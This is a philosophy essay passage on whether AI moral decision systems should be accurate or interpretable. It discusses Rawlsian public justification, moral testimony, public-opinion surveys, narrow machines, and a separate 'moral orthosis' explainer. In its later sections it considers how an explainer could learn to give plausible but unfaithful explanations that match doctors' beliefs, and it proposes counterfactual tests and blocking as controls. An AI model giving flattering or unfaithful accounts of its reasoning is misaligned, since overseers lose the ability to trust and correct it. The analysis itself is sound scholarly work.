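A tradition in political philosophy, best known from the work of John Rawls, holds that anyone who exercises power over others owes them a public justification, meaning reasons they could reasonably accept. A hospital has a good reason to install a machine that is right 99 times out of 100. But a patient can't tell from that figure whether the machine is wrong in her case, and if it is, the figure gives her no reasoning to dispute. If the hospital used the readable machine, she could read its principle before confiding in anyone, and campaign to change it if she thought it unfair.

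Opacity can also give officials an excuse. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a Covid-19 vaccination plan that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. The excuse would not have worked if the officials had been required to publish a readable rule.

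But the hospital also owes a justification to the 300 extra patients whom the readable machine wrongs, and "we wanted a rule that everyone could read" may not satisfy them. That answer would be better if the machine's mistakes were temporary. When a patient showed that the principle had failed her, the hospital could add an exception, and after enough complaints the error rate might fall from 4% to 1%. If premise 1 of the incompatibility argument is true, however, the hospital will have to keep adding exceptions, and the principle may become unreadable before it becomes reliable.

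Another argument for intelligibility comes from the debate over moral testimony, which asks whether people should act on moral advice they don't understand. Hardly anyone objects to taking a pharmacist's word about a dose, but it seems stranger to stop speaking to your brother just because a friend with good judgment says you should. Pessimists such as Hills think someone who defers in this way misses something important even if the advice is correct, because a good person acts for the reasons that make an act right.

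Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise a similar worry about machines in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). If a machine discovered moral truths that people had missed, people would have to accept "on faith" that the machine was better than they were. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of moral deskilling, a loss of moral skill through lack of practice. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite Aristotle's view that a good life includes gaining moral understanding through practice. On that view, people who handed their decisions to a machine would lose part of a good life even if every decision were correct.

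Optimists about moral testimony, such as Sliwa, reply that deferring is sometimes the conscientious thing to do. A doctor who knows that a quarrel with a patient's daughter is clouding her judgment about what to tell the daughter may ask a colleague to decide. The patient would surely prefer the colleague's correct decision to a wrong one that the doctor understood perfectly. Deskilling is a more serious problem, but it builds up over many decisions, so a hospital could let its staff practise on most cases and defer to the machine on a few. The debate also concerns taking advice, whereas Ruth's robot exercises power over her when it contacts Daniel on its own, so the demand for public justification applies more directly.

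Some people hope to avoid the choice by requiring opaque systems to explain themselves. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that this requirement defeats its own purpose. Explanations are supposed to let a person accept, challenge or overrule a machine's decision, so the person must already know which considerations are acceptable. For example, a bank employee can reject an explanation that cites a loan applicant's height and accept one that cites the applicant's debts. But if the bank already knows this, Robbins says, its programmers can write the acceptable considerations into an ordinary program instead of using a learning system. An explanation might reveal a consideration that nobody had thought of, such as an eye colour that indicates a disease. Researchers would then have to test the link, and if it held, programmers could add it to the ordinary program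 too.

If Robbins is right, nobody should use an opaque system for any decision that needs an explanation, even if it explains its decisions well. But a list of acceptable considerations, like Ross's list of duties, doesn't specify how much each one counts. People can also recognise a good reason they would never have put on a list, just as mathematicians can check proofs they couldn't have found. If a machine explained that a patient had asked for secrecy only because he was ashamed of needing help, a nurse might see why that mattered. And a person needs only a short list of forbidden considerations, such as race, to catch some of the worst explanations. Robbins's argument is stronger against anyone who expects an explanation to prove that a decision was right, since such a proof would require knowing how the considerations should combine.

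### What the public would give up

Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies, with 2,475 participants, on what the public wants from AI. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for each of 20 AI systems to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a median of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings averaged about 3.7 in two samples chosen to represent the American and British populations. Explanations mattered more to people when the stakes were higher and when a system shared out something scarce. In another study, the researchers described systems that were between 60% and 90% accurate, and ratings of how much explainability mattered fell only slightly as accuracy rose.

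People answered differently when they had to trade accuracy against explainability. In a study, 112 people used a slider that ran from an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable to one that was the reverse. On average, they placed the slider on the side of accuracy, and they moved it further that way when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions under which other participants had cared most about explanations. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,344 people representative of the American population, each of whom saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. The preference for accuracy was almost as large, but the effects of stakes and scarcity were much smaller.

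The preference wasn't strong in either experiment. The average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference, so many people must have leaned towards explanations. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) examines wording, among other things. Describing a system as "wrong in 5% of cases" may put people off, even though it means the same as "right in 95% of cases".

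It is also less clear than it seems what "accurate" means for these systems. One of them decided who would get a vaccine when there might not be enough for everyone. An accurate decision would presumably give it to the people who ought to have it, so participants may have taken a completely accurate AI to be a completely fair one. In effect, they were deciding whether to give up explanations in exchange for a machine that reliably acts rightly. No hospital can offer that choice, because it can't be sure that a machine it doesn't understand is always right.

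People who had longer to think about the question didn't always put accuracy first. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members of the public who met for five days. The jurors chose among three systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in two healthcare scenarios, but valued explainability at least as much in two scenarios outside healthcare, partly because they thought explanations help individuals and society learn and improve. It's unclear which result applies to the confidences case, because it arises in a hospital but isn't a medical question.

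Doctors may be reluctant to choose between accuracy and interpretability as a general rule. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) asked doctors and students whether they would prefer more accurate or more interpretable models in medicine, and the doctors tended to answer that it depends. Some said accuracy matters more in certain clinical situations, especially where medical knowledge is limited, as London also argues.

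Surveys can't show which demand ought to give way, but they affect the argument from public justification. If patients knew how both machines worked and still preferred the network, the hospital could tell them that it was using the machine they had chosen because it made fewer mistakes, and they could accept that reason. It would be less persuasive to a patient who had voted against the network and was then harmed by one of its errors.

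### Keeping machines to narrower work

Programs like MedEthEx can meet both demands within a tiny domain, so the hospital might give machines only work of that kind. Robbins proposes dividing tasks by whether the decisions involved need an explanation. If his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to explain herself, but if she suddenly starts dancing, he accepts "I don't know" as an answer. Opaque systems could take on tasks for which nobody needs a reason. One of his examples is a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognises cardiac arrest 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and does so 30 seconds sooner on average.

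This boundary is hard to draw. Another of Robbins's examples is a system that judges from a photograph whether a mole is malignant. He thinks it needs no explanation because a positive result simply leads to a biopsy. But if the system wrongly classifies a mole as harmless, the patient may not get a biopsy and could die of cancer. Robbins notes that the system performs poorly on dark skin. He regards this as a problem of performance, not explanation, and careful testing could indeed expose it without any explanations.

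van Wynsberghe and Robbins go further and argue that nobody has given a good reason to build artificial moral agents at all. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. The emergency-call system is in a similar position, because a human operator makes the decision. If a machine might hurt people, its makers can add safety features or restrict where people use it, as they do with lawnmowers. If it is too complex to predict, they can confine it to a setting where surprises are harmless, such as a board game. And it is inconsistent, in their view, to say that machines need ethics because they are unpredictable and then expect ethics to make people trust them.

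They also doubt that anyone could show a machine to be a better moral reasoner than people are, since this would require a standard of moral truth that everyone could know. They recommend a moratorium on the sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, to protect the public while researchers study them. They would call the remaining machines safe robots.

One of their examples works against them. They imagine a woman who has been drinking at home with her partner when he becomes violent. She tries to escape in her car, but a breathalyser detects the alcohol and the car won't start. They use the case to show how hard it would be to program a machine to prevent its own misuse. But the breathalyser is the kind of simple safety feature they recommend elsewhere. It doesn't reason about ethics, and it traps her because it can't take the violence into account. Its designers had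 made a moral decision for her before she got into the car. Replacing moral machines with safe ones doesn't remove such decisions, although it makes it clearer which humans made them.

Narrow machines also need a way to detect when they have left their domain. Suppose the hospital buys a robot that only reminds patients to take their medicine, and a patient tells it he has already swallowed the whole box. The robot could call a nurse whenever someone says anything unexpected, but then the nurses would spend much of the night answering false alarms. To call a nurse only when one was needed, it would have to recognise which remarks mattered, and that is part of the general competence its designers had hoped to leave out.

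This is a manageable problem for a robot with a few functions and staff nearby. It is much harder for the general-purpose language models that have come into use since van Wynsberghe and Robbins called for a moratorium. Developers sell these models for writing, programming and conversation, but users also ask them about family quarrels. Refusing every moral question would not keep a model out of moral decisions, because many requests have a moral side that the user hasn't noticed, such as help with a letter that would betray a friend's secret. Narrowing the domain is therefore a good policy for machines that can be confined, but it gives up the aim of acting well in every situation.

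### An opaque actor with a separate explainer

Dorobantu and Wilks would let the machine that acts remain opaque and have another program explain its actions. They call this second program a moral orthosis, after the medical term for an external support such as a leg brace. It would work with explicit rules, causes and outcomes, and look for the best explanation of what the machine did. It could also explain what people do, since they are opaque too. In *A moral companion*, Wilks combines it with a program that talks to its owner for years and learns about the owner's habits, preferences and past choices. People might consult it, as a form of therapy, to find out why they had behaved as they did.

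This division would let the network be as complicated as right action requires, while the explainer adapted what it said to a child, a doctor or a judge. But nothing in the design so far ensures that the explanations are true. An explainer that looks for a plausible account of the network's behaviour could miss the real cause, as the onlookers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments did with other people's behaviour. Wilks and Dorobantu promise only "possible explanations" and acknowledge that any behaviour will have alternative ones.

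They compare the orthosis to the courts, which also try to find the best explanation for what someone did. But a court hears from two opposing sides, and each can question the other's witnesses. A program that has learned about its owner over many years is more like a defence lawyer, and a manufacturer's program might favour the manufacturer. To be more like a court, the hospital would need a second explainer from an independent source, with access to the same records and a reason to look for mistakes in the first one's explanation.

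The people who receive explanations can't be relied on to keep them faithful. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, laypeople tended to trust a model more when its explanations were faithful, though the results were not always statistically significant. For domain experts, including doctors, trust depended instead on whether the explanation matched their own view. If a company improved its explainer by asking doctors which explanations they trusted, the explainer might learn to produce explanations that matched what they already believed. It would then be least likely to reveal a fault in the model that the doctors shared.

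A better safeguard would be to require the explainer to predict what the network would do if certain facts were different, before anyone reruns the network. An explainer that cited Ruth's danger would fail this test, because it would wrongly predict that her robot would keep the surprise party secret. The cases would have to be new to the explainer, and an outsider should choose them, since a manufacturer could pick the ones its explainer got right. Even an explainer that passed every test could be wrong about untested cases. It might also predict correctly from the wrong features, as in Rudin's example of the imitation that uses race, so the tests should separate features that usually occur together.

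The hospital could also let the explainer block any of the network's decisions that it couldn't justify. The explainer's reason would then be part of the cause of the decision, because the network could not have acted without it. Wilks recalls that the AI researcher Donald Michie suggested a similar arrangement, not entirely seriously, in which AI would be wrapped around old programs that nobody understood any more, to stop them from doing anything disastrous.

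But this control also blocks correct decisions. Suppose the network makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and the explainer blocks 500, including 60 of the wrong ones. The hospital avoids more than half of its mistakes, but it also loses 440 correct decisions, which the staff must make themselves. Whether this is worthwhile depends on why the explainer couldn't justify those 440. If premise 1 is true, many of them will be cases in which the right decision is an exception to every principle the explainer has, and the staff won't have a principle for those cases either.
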